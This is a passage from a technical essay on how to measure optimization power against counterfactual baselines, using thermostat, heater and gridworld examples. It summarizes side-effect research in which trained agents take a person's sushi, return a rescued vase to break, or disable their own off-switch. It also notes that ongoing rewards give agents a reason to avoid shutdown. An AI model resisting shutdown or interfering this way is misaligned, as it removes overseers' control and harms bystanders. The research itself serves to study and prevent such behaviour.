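Either version can depend heavily on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the heater has a dial with 31 settings, which lead to each whole-degree temperature from 5 to 35°C. The actual setting beats the average by 7.7 degrees, or 1.73 standard deviations. Now add a faulty setting that starts a fire, with a utility of −3,200. The first score rises to 107.5 because the fire lowers the average utility. The second falls to 0.19 because the fire increases the standard deviation by a larger factor than it increases the gap. The thermostat behaves exactly as before and never uses the faulty setting. The score in bits barely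 changes, from 4.95 to 5.

### Using a fixed reference agent

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a post by Bagiński, describes a more general version. We choose a reference agent, put it in the same environment, and measure every other agent by how much better or worse it does than the reference agent. The reference agent may always output a null action, but it doesn't have to. If we also specify how likely each starting state is, running the reference agent gives a probability for every state at every later time, which the formula requires.

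Comparing a controller with an average one doesn't require us to decide what doing nothing means. For example, we could compare a driver with an average licensed driver, which is probably closer to what people mean when they call someone a good driver. We can also compare different controllers in the same environment this way, provided that they have the same sensors and controls, so we couldn't use a reference driver for a car to evaluate a missile's controller.

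But a reasonable choice of reference agent can still give a silly number. Suppose the reference is an ordinary on-off thermostat that runs the heater at full power below 20°C and switches it off otherwise. In our room it eventually alternates between 19.2 and 20.8°C. It is never within half a degree of the target, so our thermostat again scores infinity. If we accept anything within one degree, the score drops to 0 bits because the on-off thermostat succeeds too.

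| Replacement | What the room does in the long run | Chance of being within 0.5°C of 20 | Thermostat's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater removed, or always off | Falls towards 5°C | 0 | Infinite |
| Heater always at 1.5, its average command | Stays at 20°C | 1 | 0 bits |
| New random command at every step | Varies around 20°C, with a standard deviation of 1.99°C | About 0.20 | 2.3 bits |
| One random command for the whole run | Settles anywhere from 5 to 35°C, all equally likely | 1/30 | 4.9 bits |
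| On-off thermostat | Alternates between 19.2 and 20.8°C | 0 | Infinite |

Some scores are zero or infinite because nothing in this room is random. A replacement that follows a fixed rule from a known starting temperature can produce only one run. That run is either good enough or it isn't, so the probability of a good enough run is 1 or 0. The scores in between come entirely from randomness that we added.

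The choice of baseline can't reverse the order of two outcomes in the same room, just as the choice between counting the walker's positions and its paths can't. A second thermostat that left the room two degrees from its target would still come second, whether it was scored against a new random command at every step (0.5 bits) or a single random command (2.9 bits).

### Rewarding one agent among many

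Researchers who train groups of agents have used such baselines for decades. If every agent in a large group receives the group's total utility as its reward, each will struggle to notice the effect of its own actions among everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, instead give agent i a difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action clamped to cᵢ)

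Here z is the list of everyone's actions, G is the total utility and cᵢ is a fixed action. They call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so for every choice of cᵢ, a change in the agent's action changes its reward by exactly as much as it changes the total. An agent that improves its own reward while the others stay the same therefore also improves the total.

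That guarantee makes a difference reward useful for training, but it doesn't help us measure optimization power. Adding a constant to all of a learner's rewards doesn't change which action is better, but it does change the measurement. If total utility is minus the room's long-run distance from 20°C, our heater's difference reward is 15 when we clamp its command to 0 but zero when we clamp it to 1.5, even though both rewards would teach it to keep the room at 20°C.

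The clamp can still affect how quickly agents learn. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 60 agents deciding which nights of the week to go to a bar that is no fun when it is too empty or too crowded. They compared clamping an agent to three actions that no agent could choose: staying at home all week, attending every night, and attending a fraction of each night, which is the average action. The average action worked well in every version of the problem. Attending every night worked badly when agents went out only once or twice a week, but did as well as the average action when they went out six times, because the two were then almost the same.

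Their other variant, the "aristocrat utility", averages the total utility over the agent's possible actions instead of using one fixed action. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested it on choosing a set of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancel out. With 1,000 devices, it did up to twenty times better than a simple search. The average is weighted by the agent's own action probabilities, which change once the agent starts learning from the reward, so the reward no longer matches its definition.

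The problem is worse for measurement because a thermostat always gives the same command at the same temperature. Averaging over its own action probabilities therefore gives the result it actually got, and its score is zero. More generally, an agent would lose credit as it became more reliable. We can avoid this by weighting the actions equally, as the commenter on Altair's post did, but then we are again choosing the probabilities ourselves.

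Clamping can also mean editing the recorded history instead of rerunning the world with another action. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, applied difference rewards to routers that send packets across a network. They set everything in the history that the agent's choice affected to zero and left the rest as it was. They call this operation "fictional" because the resulting history needn't obey the laws of the system. They consider this a strength, as nobody has to work out what would have happened. In their simulations, the usual method of sending packets by the shortest path had a routing cost per packet up to 32% higher than their method.

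Setting everything the controller affects to zero would be a poor way to measure our thermostat, because the heater's commands affect every later temperature. With a Celsius thermometer, the heater would get credit for 20°C of warming, although without it the room would only fall to 5°C. With a Fahrenheit thermometer, zero would be −17.8°C, and the heater would get credit for 37.8°C.

Researchers still use difference rewards for teams of AI agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), for example, credits each worker agent with the reward for a recorded run minus the reward for the same run with that agent masked out.

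### Two heaters that can each do the job

Now suppose the room has two heaters, either of which can keep it at 20°C. One is running, and the other is on standby and takes over instantly if the first one fails. Removing either heater alone doesn't change the temperature, so each gets zero credit, although the room would fall to 5°C if both were removed.

This is the backup problem, and the other replacements can have it too. If the running heater is idle or acts at random, the standby can still correct the temperature. In *draft the optimization toolbox*, Altair suggests locating an optimizer by changing parts of a system and checking which changes stop the optimization, and gives evolution as an example. If we destroyed any one square mile of life on Earth, the surrounding life would eventually fill it in again. By this test the optimization isn't in any particular square mile, and Altair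 concludes that evolution is an optimizer without a location.

The two heaters also show that the original measure is ambiguous about which processes to remove. A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* measures how improbable the result would be if "that process were not present", which gives each heater 0 bits. *What is optimization power, formally?* uses a baseline with no optimization processes. Removing both heaters makes the score infinite, but that score is for the pair, and we still don't know how much each heater contributed.

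Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found something similar in teams of language models that pass text to one another. They assigned credit to each agent in two ways, by removing it and rerunning the team, and by tracing whose content ended up in the answer. On medical questions, tracing gave 38% of the credit to the agent that assessed risk and 22% to the one that recommended what to do next, while removal gave them 5% and 78%. They say removal becomes unreliable when other agents can reconstruct or repair what is missing. Each rerun also changes the text later agents see, so the difference between runs reflects more than the removed agent's contribution.

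Removal can also give too much credit. If a heater needs both a thermostat and a heating element, removing either one makes the room 15 degrees colder, so the two parts together get credit for 30 degrees. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which a team of three agents earns 14 points but their difference rewards add up to 15. Credits like these aren't shares of a total, but perhaps giving them isn't always a mistake. Every link in a chain is necessary for the chain to hold, and we might be happy to call each link fully responsible.

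### What an equal split assumes

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does divide a total into shares. Each participant's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the participants could join one at a time. With our two heaters, whichever joins first raises the room from 5 to 20°C and the other adds nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets 7.5 of the 15 degrees.

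The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) list in *It Pays to Brag?*. The shares must add up to the total. A participant that never adds anything gets nothing. Two participants that always add the same amount get the same share. If we add two tasks together, each participant's share of the combined value is the sum of its shares in the separate tasks.

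The third condition is the questionable one for the heaters. Even if the running heater warmed the room all winter and the standby never switched on, they get equal shares because either could have done the job alone. Equal shares seem reasonable for measuring how much each heater protects the room against a breakdown, but they seem wrong for determining which heater optimized the temperature on this run.

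Doron-Arad and Mossel prove a result that seems at first to rule out this kind of credit. They consider someone who could produce the same result in several ways, such as by different proofs of a theorem. They split the value of everyone's contributions into a part for the proof used and a part for the alternatives. The second part is worth nothing for the proof that was used, so its shares must add up to zero. No share can be negative, so each one is zero. By the condition about adding tasks together, the alternatives then don't change anyone's final share.

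Whether the standby heater gets any credit depends on what we count as the value of each group of participants. If we count only the heat that each group supplied on this run, the running heater gets all 15 degrees. If we count the temperature that each group could have maintained by itself, the two heaters get 7.5 degrees each. Doron-Arad and Mossel say that their theorem doesn't forbid using counterfactuals to define these values. The four conditions determine how to divide the total once we have the values, but not how to find them.

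The split also depends on what counts as a participant. Suppose we count the standby heater's thermostat and heating element as two participants, each useless without the other. The running heater's share rises from 7.5 to 10 degrees and the two standby parts get 2.5 each, although nothing in the room has changed. Shapley values average over every order of joining, so a perfect duplicate gets half the shared credit, as the standby heater does when counted as one participant. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which uses Shapley values for teams of AI agents, says that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no marginal credit, but this is true only if the other agent has already joined.

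With two heaters, we have to work out four cases (neither, either one alone, and both), and each additional participant doubles the number. We also need amounts, such as degrees, because we can't divide a ranking of temperatures.

The split needs its own baseline, because we have to decide what the room is like without a given heater. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats the actions in a run as the participants and makes this choice explicit by replacing those left out with actions drawn at random from a baseline policy. We assumed that a missing heater gives no heat. If it instead kept giving its usual output, which is 1.5 for the running heater and 0 for the standby, the room would stay at 20°C with both heaters "missing", and there would be no temperature difference to divide between them.

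## Baselines that move along the run

The score depends on when the comparison begins. A room whose heater was just removed is warmer than one that never had a heater. In a run of ten steps, we could stop the controller at the start, just before the last step, or anywhere in between. Each choice gives a different unobserved run to compare with the actual one.

Researchers have studied this choice most closely in work on side effects. They train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to take actions that earn numerical rewards. If we reward a robot only for carrying a box across a room, it may break a vase on the way, because nobody mentioned the vase. Instead of listing everything the robot shouldn't break, researchers subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

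total reward = task reward − β × d(sₜ, s′ₜ)

Here sₜ is the actual state at step t, s′ₜ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

### Three places to branch off

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines:

- The starting state, s₀.
- Inaction since the start, sₜ⁽⁰⁾, which is the state at step t if the agent had done nothing throughout.
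- Stepwise inaction, sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, which is the state at step t if the agent had acted normally until step t − 1 and then done nothing for one step.

The number in brackets is the step at which the comparison leaves the actual run. Stepwise inaction comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019).

We can apply all three to the thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C, if we take "doing nothing" to mean switching the heater off. After ten steps, they give very different measures of the thermostat's effect.

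| Baseline | Comparison room at step 10 | Heater's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, s₀ | 20°C | 0 degrees |
| Inaction since the start, s₁₀⁽⁰⁾ | 10.2°C | 9.8 degrees |
| Stepwise inaction, s₁₀⁽⁹⁾ | 18.5°C | 1.5 degrees |

### Interference and offsetting

The starting state is the easiest baseline to use because it actually occurred. But measuring from it counts every later change as the agent's doing, even the movement of a clock's hands. An agent penalized for every change has a reason to prevent changes caused by people or natural processes. Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of prevention interference.

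They tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it removes the sushi from the belt. A second gridworld tests the baseline of inaction since the start. Its belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off.

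Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with several measures of the distance d. One was relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. Another was attainable utility, the average change in how well the agent could achieve other goals. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, chose the β that gave the best behaviour, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. On their scale, 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired.

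In the sushi world, both measures scored 0 with the starting state as the baseline, because the agent took the person's food. Both scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline. With a simpler measure, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, the agent avoided interfering even when the baseline was the starting state, but only because the moving belt made that state unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices.

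In the vase world, the starting state worked well as a baseline, but inaction since the start caused problems. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the rescued vase stays intact. With the usual form of relative reachability, which treats states as less reachable the longer they take to reach, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing one's own useful effect to get closer to the baseline is called offsetting. Every measure passed with stepwise inaction, because the agent is penalized for a change only once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later.

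Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. These two tests therefore show mainly that a bad baseline can cause harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened. A third world, in which the agent could push a box irretrievably into a corner, showed a benefit from the penalty. The agent with no penalty scored 0, while agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

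Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds. Their penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the future reward the agent could get from goal i after that action. They generated 30 such goals at random. The agents in their comparison of baselines planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. With stepwise inaction, the agent passed all five tests. When they changed only the baseline to inaction since the start, it failed one test by putting a rescued vase back on its belt. With the starting state it failed two, blocking a pallet that was moving by itself and disabling its own off-switch.

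### Effects that arrive later

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. At the next step the vase is already falling, so it will break even if the agent does nothing from then on. When it lands, the baseline state also contains a broken vase, so the comparison shows no difference.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. We take the state after the agent's action and the state after doing nothing, simulate both forwards with the agent idle, and compare the results. The vase then breaks in only one of the two simulations.

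The off-switch test shows how much this can matter. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only other goal in the penalty is to stay on, worth 1 per step. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately gains only one step's reward, and the penalty is 1. If we instead compare disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996), or 250, because Turner and colleagues count each step's reward as worth 0.996 of the previous one. The version of their agent without rollouts failed this test.

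Even rollouts don't solve every case. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) imagine an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalised for opening the door. But once the door is open, the baseline of doing nothing includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. A 2020 post by Krakovna, which Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter, gives a more alarming example. An agent accelerates a car towards its destination, and if it then did nothing, the car would run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and stopping at the light doesn't reduce that penalty.

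Closing the door and stopping the car are both offsetting, and we want the agent to do them. Krakovna and colleagues therefore changed their recommendation in 2020 to a baseline of inaction since the start of the run. To stop the agent from returning the vase to the belt, they would reward it for every state in which the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue.

They also defined interference more exactly. A penalty or bonus encourages interference if, with the task reward removed, the agent could do better than by following the baseline policy. They proved that a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable doesn't encourage interference in a deterministic world if the baseline is inaction since the start. In the sushi world, an agent with this bonus took the sushi in every episode when the bonus had no baseline and in none when it had one. When a neural network estimated the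 bonus, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue that changing the task reward isn't enough, because a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects in the rewarded states. An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task also has a reason to avoid being switched off. Many tasks, such as keeping a room warm, have no finished state. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of achieving the goal, which the agent should leave alone, from other effects, which it may undo. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a clear goal state.

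The debate hasn't produced an agreed baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, because it doesn't penalize the same effect repeatedly and gives no penalty for doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the attainable-utility penalty to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts the penalty's weight during use, but keeps a designated baseline action. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents by evaluating the agents rather than by training them.

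*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price the risks of AI agents in which a contract fixes the null action for each situation in advance. This prevents the operator from seeing the price first and then picking the default that makes the agent's effect look smallest. The same rule would help in measuring optimization power, where someone who wanted a high score would be tempted to pick the default that makes the effect look largest.

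### A world in which the AI was never switched on

Inaction since the start can mean that the agent is present but idle, as in the gridworlds, or that nobody ever switched it on. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses the second meaning. In its example, the signal that starts an AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The AI is penalized for making the world given X differ from the world given ¬X.

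To compare the two, they describe each world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. If V is the whole list of values, one version of the penalty is

R = maxᵥ |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|

The unreliable wire gives ¬X a real chance of happening, so its conditional probabilities make sense and nobody has to choose a null action. But the world given ¬X may differ from ours in more than the AI's absence. Armstrong and Levinstein note that engineers whose AI failed to start would probably try again, and the comparison world might soon contain a working AI. They also suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box so that people outside can't see whether it is on. Otherwise its mere presence could change what they do, and the comparison would count those changes as its impact.

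One of their examples shows that an AI can have high optimization power and almost no impact penalty relative to the same baseline. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector makes the choice if the AI never starts. Later the users announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares only worlds with the same announcement. A lucky random tip would have led to a very similar world, so the penalty for a correct tip is almost zero. But the random selector finds the best stock only once in a thousand times, so a correct tip scores about 10 bits of optimization power.

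The comparison also has to specify what other AIs are doing. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, with Alice supplying one coordinate and Bob the other. Each AI is penalized only for its effects in worlds where the other is off. If Bob is off, the laser misses whatever Alice does, so she can supply the right coordinate with almost no penalty. The same is true for Bob, so together they can save the Earth. By contrast, either of the two heaters could warm the room alone, so each makes a difference only if the other is off.

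### From changes to improvements

A side-effect penalty measures how much an agent changed its environment, whereas optimization power measures how much it improved the outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a similar distinction between baselines for measuring impact and reference values for judging performance. One reference value it discusses, which Kosoy proposed in 2021, is the expected performance of an agent that always hands its decisions to a human.

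We can also train an agent with one baseline and measure it with another. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents in a game with billions of possible states, where patterns of living cells grow and die by themselves. Their penalty compared each action with doing nothing at that step, but they measured side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed naturally since the start. In the task with the most spontaneous change, their agent had 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty and earned 111% of its reward. An agent penalized for departing from the starting state usually earned nothing in that task, although it had fewer side effects than theirs in two of the three more static tasks.

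A poor baseline gives the wrong number for the thermostat, but it doesn't give the thermostat an incentive to interfere or offset, because nobody rewards it for its score. If the baseline is the starting state, the thermostat gets no credit for keeping the room warm against the cold, and would get credit for a warm afternoon.

The choice between the two inaction baselines also matters less for measuring improvement, provided that we simulate every comparison to the end of the run. Let Vₖ be the value of the final outcome if the controller acts normally for k steps and then does nothing until the end. Stepwise inaction credits step k with Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁. When we add up the credits for all n steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

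(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

The steps' credits add up to exactly the difference in value between the actual run and a run with no action from the start. For the heater, if value is the final temperature, capped at 20°C, the first of ten steps gets 0.6 degrees of credit, because most of its heat has leaked away by the end, and the last gets 1.5. All ten steps together get 9.8 degrees. Adding up the immediate differences instead would give 15 degrees after ten steps and 150 after a hundred, although the unheated room is never more than 15 degrees colder than the heated one.

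This also handles the open door. Opening it counts as losing one vase and closing it as gaining one, so the total is zero. Stepwise penalties fail here because they discard the sign of the change. Relative reachability counts only losses, so closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty for opening it, and a penalty for changes in either direction may penalize both actions.

We can divide a score in bits in the same way. Let pₖ be the probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one if the baseline takes over after step k. Step k gets log₂ pₖ − log₂ pₖ₋₁, and the total is the usual score, −log₂ p₀, as long as none of the probabilities is zero. For the walker that takes ten steps to the right, with random steps as the baseline, each step gets 1 bit. If the walker steps left once and right nine times, the total is 6.54 bits no matter when the left step comes. But the left step gets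 −2.46 bits if it comes first, because it rules out most of the good endings, and 0 bits if it comes last.

The credit for a single step can still be misleading. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction rollouts include an agent's action but not the later actions it planned to follow it with. By this method, a pilot's take-off counts as a disaster because nobody lands the plane in the rollout, and the later steps get the credit for preventing a crash.

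Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's own policy, rather than inaction, after its action. For measurement, we could skip one of the controller's actions and then let it continue normally, but this underrates controllers that recover well. If the heater misses one step, the room falls to 18.5°C and our thermostat halves the remaining error at every later step. The credits for ten steps then add up to 3 degrees instead of 9.8. A thermostat that corrected the whole error in one step would get 1.5. This is the backup problem again, with the controller's later actions serving as the backup for the one we removed.

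The starting state is the only one of the three baselines that requires no unobserved run. Inaction since the start requires one, and dividing the credit among ten steps requires ten, each branching off from the actual run at a different moment. A penalty and an optimization score that use the same baseline require the same unobserved runs.

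## Whose probabilities the baseline uses

After we choose an unobserved run to compare with the actual one, we still need to know how likely the unobserved run was to end well. In our heated room example, the probabilities came from random commands we added. For a real missile or robot, they are usually somebody's beliefs, which change as people learn more.

Garrett Baker objected to this in the 2023 discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. If optimization power is improbability, learning how an agent works should make its outputs less optimized, because they become easier to predict. A programmer who knows where an algorithm will end up would have to say it no longer optimizes. Similarly, someone who understood the missile completely would expect it to hit the lorry and would score the flight at 0 bits.

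A similar worry came up in 2008, in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Yudkowsky argued that the measure shouldn't depend on how hard a problem is for a particular searcher. Otherwise, he wrote, checkers would require no optimization power, because a program could already play it provably correctly, as mechanically as water runs downhill. He instead considered the program the most powerful possible optimizer for checkers from the standard starting position, and thought it irrelevant that its play was deterministic and provably correct.

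### Supposing that there is no optimizer

Altair's answer to Baker is that we measure the surprise under the supposition that no optimizer is present, whatever we actually believe. This separates two probabilities:

- P(success), which is what the observer expects to happen.
- P(success | no optimizer), which is what the formula uses.

Understanding the missile brings the first probability close to 1 but doesn't change the second. The missile's success surprises us less, but the missile is still just as much of an optimizer.

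That answers the objection as Baker first put it, but Baker still found the definition strange. It seemed like defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. To find out which part of the world is the atom, we would have to replace different parts with random noise until the hypothesis failed. Altair replied that Yudkowsky's formula measures the amount of optimization without defining it, just as length measures an object without defining "object". The comparison is only partly right, because people with accurate rulers will agree on a table's length but can still disagree about what would have happened without the optimizer.

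This supposition also differs from ordinary ignorance, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair imagines space probes that land all over a foggy planet and roll to the bottoms of its craters. The planet is foggy because the result is surprising only if we expect level ground and don't know about the craters. A good map would reduce the score to almost nothing if the baseline is what we would expect from orbit, but it would make no difference if the baseline is the same planet with its craters filled in.

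Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, answered Baker with the example of the room-tidying robot, which scores 11 bits because its builder gives the room a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. The score is still 11 bits if the builder is certain that the robot will succeed. It does depend on the builder's uncertainty about the room without the robot, but a builder who is surer that the room would stay messy gives it a smaller chance of being tidy, which raises the robot's score.

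New information can also lower the score. Suppose the builder has a flatmate who is equally likely to be at home or away. Without the robot, the room would have a 1 in 2 chance of being tidy if the flatmate is at home and a 1 in 32 chance if the flatmate is away. Before the builder finds out where the flatmate is, the overall chance is 17 in 64 and the robot scores 1.9 bits. Afterwards, the robot scores 1 bit if the flatmate is at home and 5 bits if away, an average of 3. Information about the room without the robot never lowers the expected score, because halving a probability adds a bit, while raising it by the same amount removes less than a bit. So better-informed observers will tend to give higher scores, which is the opposite of what Baker feared.

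However, complete information causes a different problem. If the room is deterministic, someone who knew everything about it would assign a probability of 1 or 0 to its being tidy without the robot. The score would then be zero or infinite, as it was when we replaced our thermostat with a fixed rule. MacDermott says we have to avoid probabilities of 0, as Bayesians normally do, but that amounts to assuming that the observer is never completely certain. A score of 11 bits requires either real chance or an observer who doesn't know whether the room would have been tidy without the robot.

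Another commenter argued that once we know the robot cleans the room, no relevant counterfactual remains. The baseline consists of counterfactuals, which the commenter said exist only in the mind. MacDermott replied that this would be an argument against using counterfactuals to define anything. Anyone who accepts the commenter's argument can instead use the controlled experiment with and without the robot.

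The experiment uses frequencies instead of beliefs, but the experimenter still has to decide what can vary between trials. A deterministic room can be tidy in 1 trial out of 2,048 only if the experimenter lets something vary, such as whether the flatmate is at home.

### An asteroid on a known course

*[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* considers an asteroid that hits a planet. Astronomers can predict the collision years in advance, so it doesn't surprise them, and it is unclear in what sense the asteroid pushed the world into an improbable state. The post adds that the success of Tesla and SpaceX wouldn't have surprised a sufficiently powerful predictor either, although many of the post's readers would call Elon Musk a powerful optimizer.

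A commenter replied that without the asteroid there would have been no collision. This is the same answer Altair gave, but if we rank a collision above every other outcome, it gives the asteroid an infinite score, because the probability of a collision without the asteroid is zero. We could instead compare it with an asteroid that sets off in a random direction from as far away as the Sun. From there, the Earth covers about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky, so an asteroid that hits it in a straight line scores 31 bits, while our missile, which steered, scored at most 20.

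In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky gives a separate test, which the asteroid fails. He says we should describe something as an optimizer only if we have no better description. Calling something an optimizer is useful when we can't predict the intermediate steps in detail but can predict a narrow final outcome. We can calculate every step of the asteroid's path, so calling it an optimizer adds nothing.

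Baker's objection applies to this test, and Yudkowsky accepts this. He says a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals, because it could model our brains like the moving parts of a machine. So whether it is useful to call something an optimizer depends on how well the observer can predict it. The score in bits doesn't have to depend on this. For example, learning the asteroid's exact orbit doesn't change the chance that a randomly directed asteroid would hit the Earth.

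### A taco in the desert

The commenter who said that counterfactuals exist only in the mind also made the stronger objection that constructing the right default distribution is "the entire problem".

The commenter imagines two buttons. One brings about the best possible world by your standards, and the other gives you a taco. If we weight all possible outcomes equally, pressing the first button shows vastly more optimization power, although both are equally easy to press. Equal weighting also leaves out how much easier it is to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert.

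We can fix both problems by using unequal weights. If the default is to press one of the two buttons at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. If we also think that a person has a 1 in 4 chance of getting a taco in the next hour in Berkeley, and a one in a million chance in the desert, then the Berkeley taco scores 2 bits and the desert taco scores about 20. But we had to assume that a taco is less likely in the desert, when we wanted to use the measure to find out how hard the task was.

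These numbers also assume that the person looking for a taco in Berkeley can walk into a shop and pay for one. If the default is random muscle movements, a person in Berkeley will almost certainly not get a taco either.

Yudkowsky also argues that we take a certain level of intelligence for granted, so a solution that is obvious to us doesn't seem improbable or impressive, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would struggle to find it. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress. They were judging programs against solutions that any human would find obvious, and the programs often did worse.

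A reader of the same essay compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to produce a nice-sounding song as an MP3 file of the same length. This seems much harder but scores less, because many more strings qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because we immediately think of a short program for it. It would be the harder task for someone who tries strings at random and learns only whether each one is right. The same string of identical bits therefore scores almost ten million bits if the baseline uses a blind guesser's probabilities, and almost none if it uses a programmer's.

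The commenter seems right that most of the difficulty is in choosing the default distribution. Some distributions are still better than others. Someone who thinks a stranded traveller has a 1 in 4 chance of finding a taco in the desert is wrong, and would lose money betting on it. The commenter also expects a correct default to exist, but thinks it is hard to find because it depends on both the world and our model of it.

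### Complexity instead of belief

The same commenter objected that if probabilities are only beliefs, we end up saying that ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain of their state. Altair answered that we could use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a complete description of something. The molecules in ice are more regularly arranged than those in water, so an ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of water, whatever anyone believes about it. Altair suggested that a system is being objectively optimized if the complexity of its state is falling, but was still working out the mathematics.

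Altair explains in *Draft: Detecting optimization* that if we can choose any preference ordering, we can choose one that puts the final state at the top, and then every process looks like a strong optimizer. Altair compares this with a coin that lands heads 20 times in a row. A fair coin is exactly as likely to produce this sequence as any other sequence of 20 flips, but we rightly suspect that the coin isn't fair.

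Suppose we start with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a coin always lands heads. After 20 heads in a row, an always-heads coin is about 1,000 times as likely as a fair one. If the flips look random, the coin could still be rigged to produce exactly that sequence, but there are over a million possible sequences of 20 flips. If we divide the same 1 in 1,000 chance equally among coins rigged for each sequence, the fair coin remains about 1,000 times as likely as the one rigged for the sequence we saw. All heads deserves a larger share because a short program can produce it. Low complexity also covers patterns we might not notice, such as the binary digits of pi.

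We have some reason to expect optimized states to be simple. Altair points out that if an optimizer stores its target, the description of the target has to be much smaller than a description of the whole state, because the optimizer is part of that state. Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* that the extreme solutions to combinatorial problems, where we choose among a finite number of arrangements, are more likely to have low complexity, but only under certain circumstances.

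The suggestion still doesn't take into account what anyone prefers. A room at a steady 5°C is about as simple as one at a steady 20°C, so we can't tell from complexity whether the thermostat worked. A pond that freezes overnight becomes simpler without any controller. Altair might accept this, since Altair's concept of optimization includes balls rolling into basins. A card-shuffling machine is a harder case, because it does its job by making a new deck more complex. Altair notes in the draft that it needs a section on how optimization by any computable criterion would reduce complexity, but the draft doesn't include that section.

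A more basic problem is that the complexity of a whole isolated system can hardly fall if its laws are deterministic and reversible, as they are in classical mechanics. Given the present state, the laws and the time elapsed, a program can calculate the earlier state, so the shortest description of the earlier state can't be much longer than that of the present one. Writing down the number of nanoseconds in a year takes about 55 bits, so the complexity can fall by only about that much in a year, plus a constant for the program and the laws. Freezing a litre of water reduces the water's complexity by something like 10²⁶ bits, but the complexity of its surroundings rises by at least about as much. We can therefore see a large fall only in part of the system, and we have to choose which part to look at.

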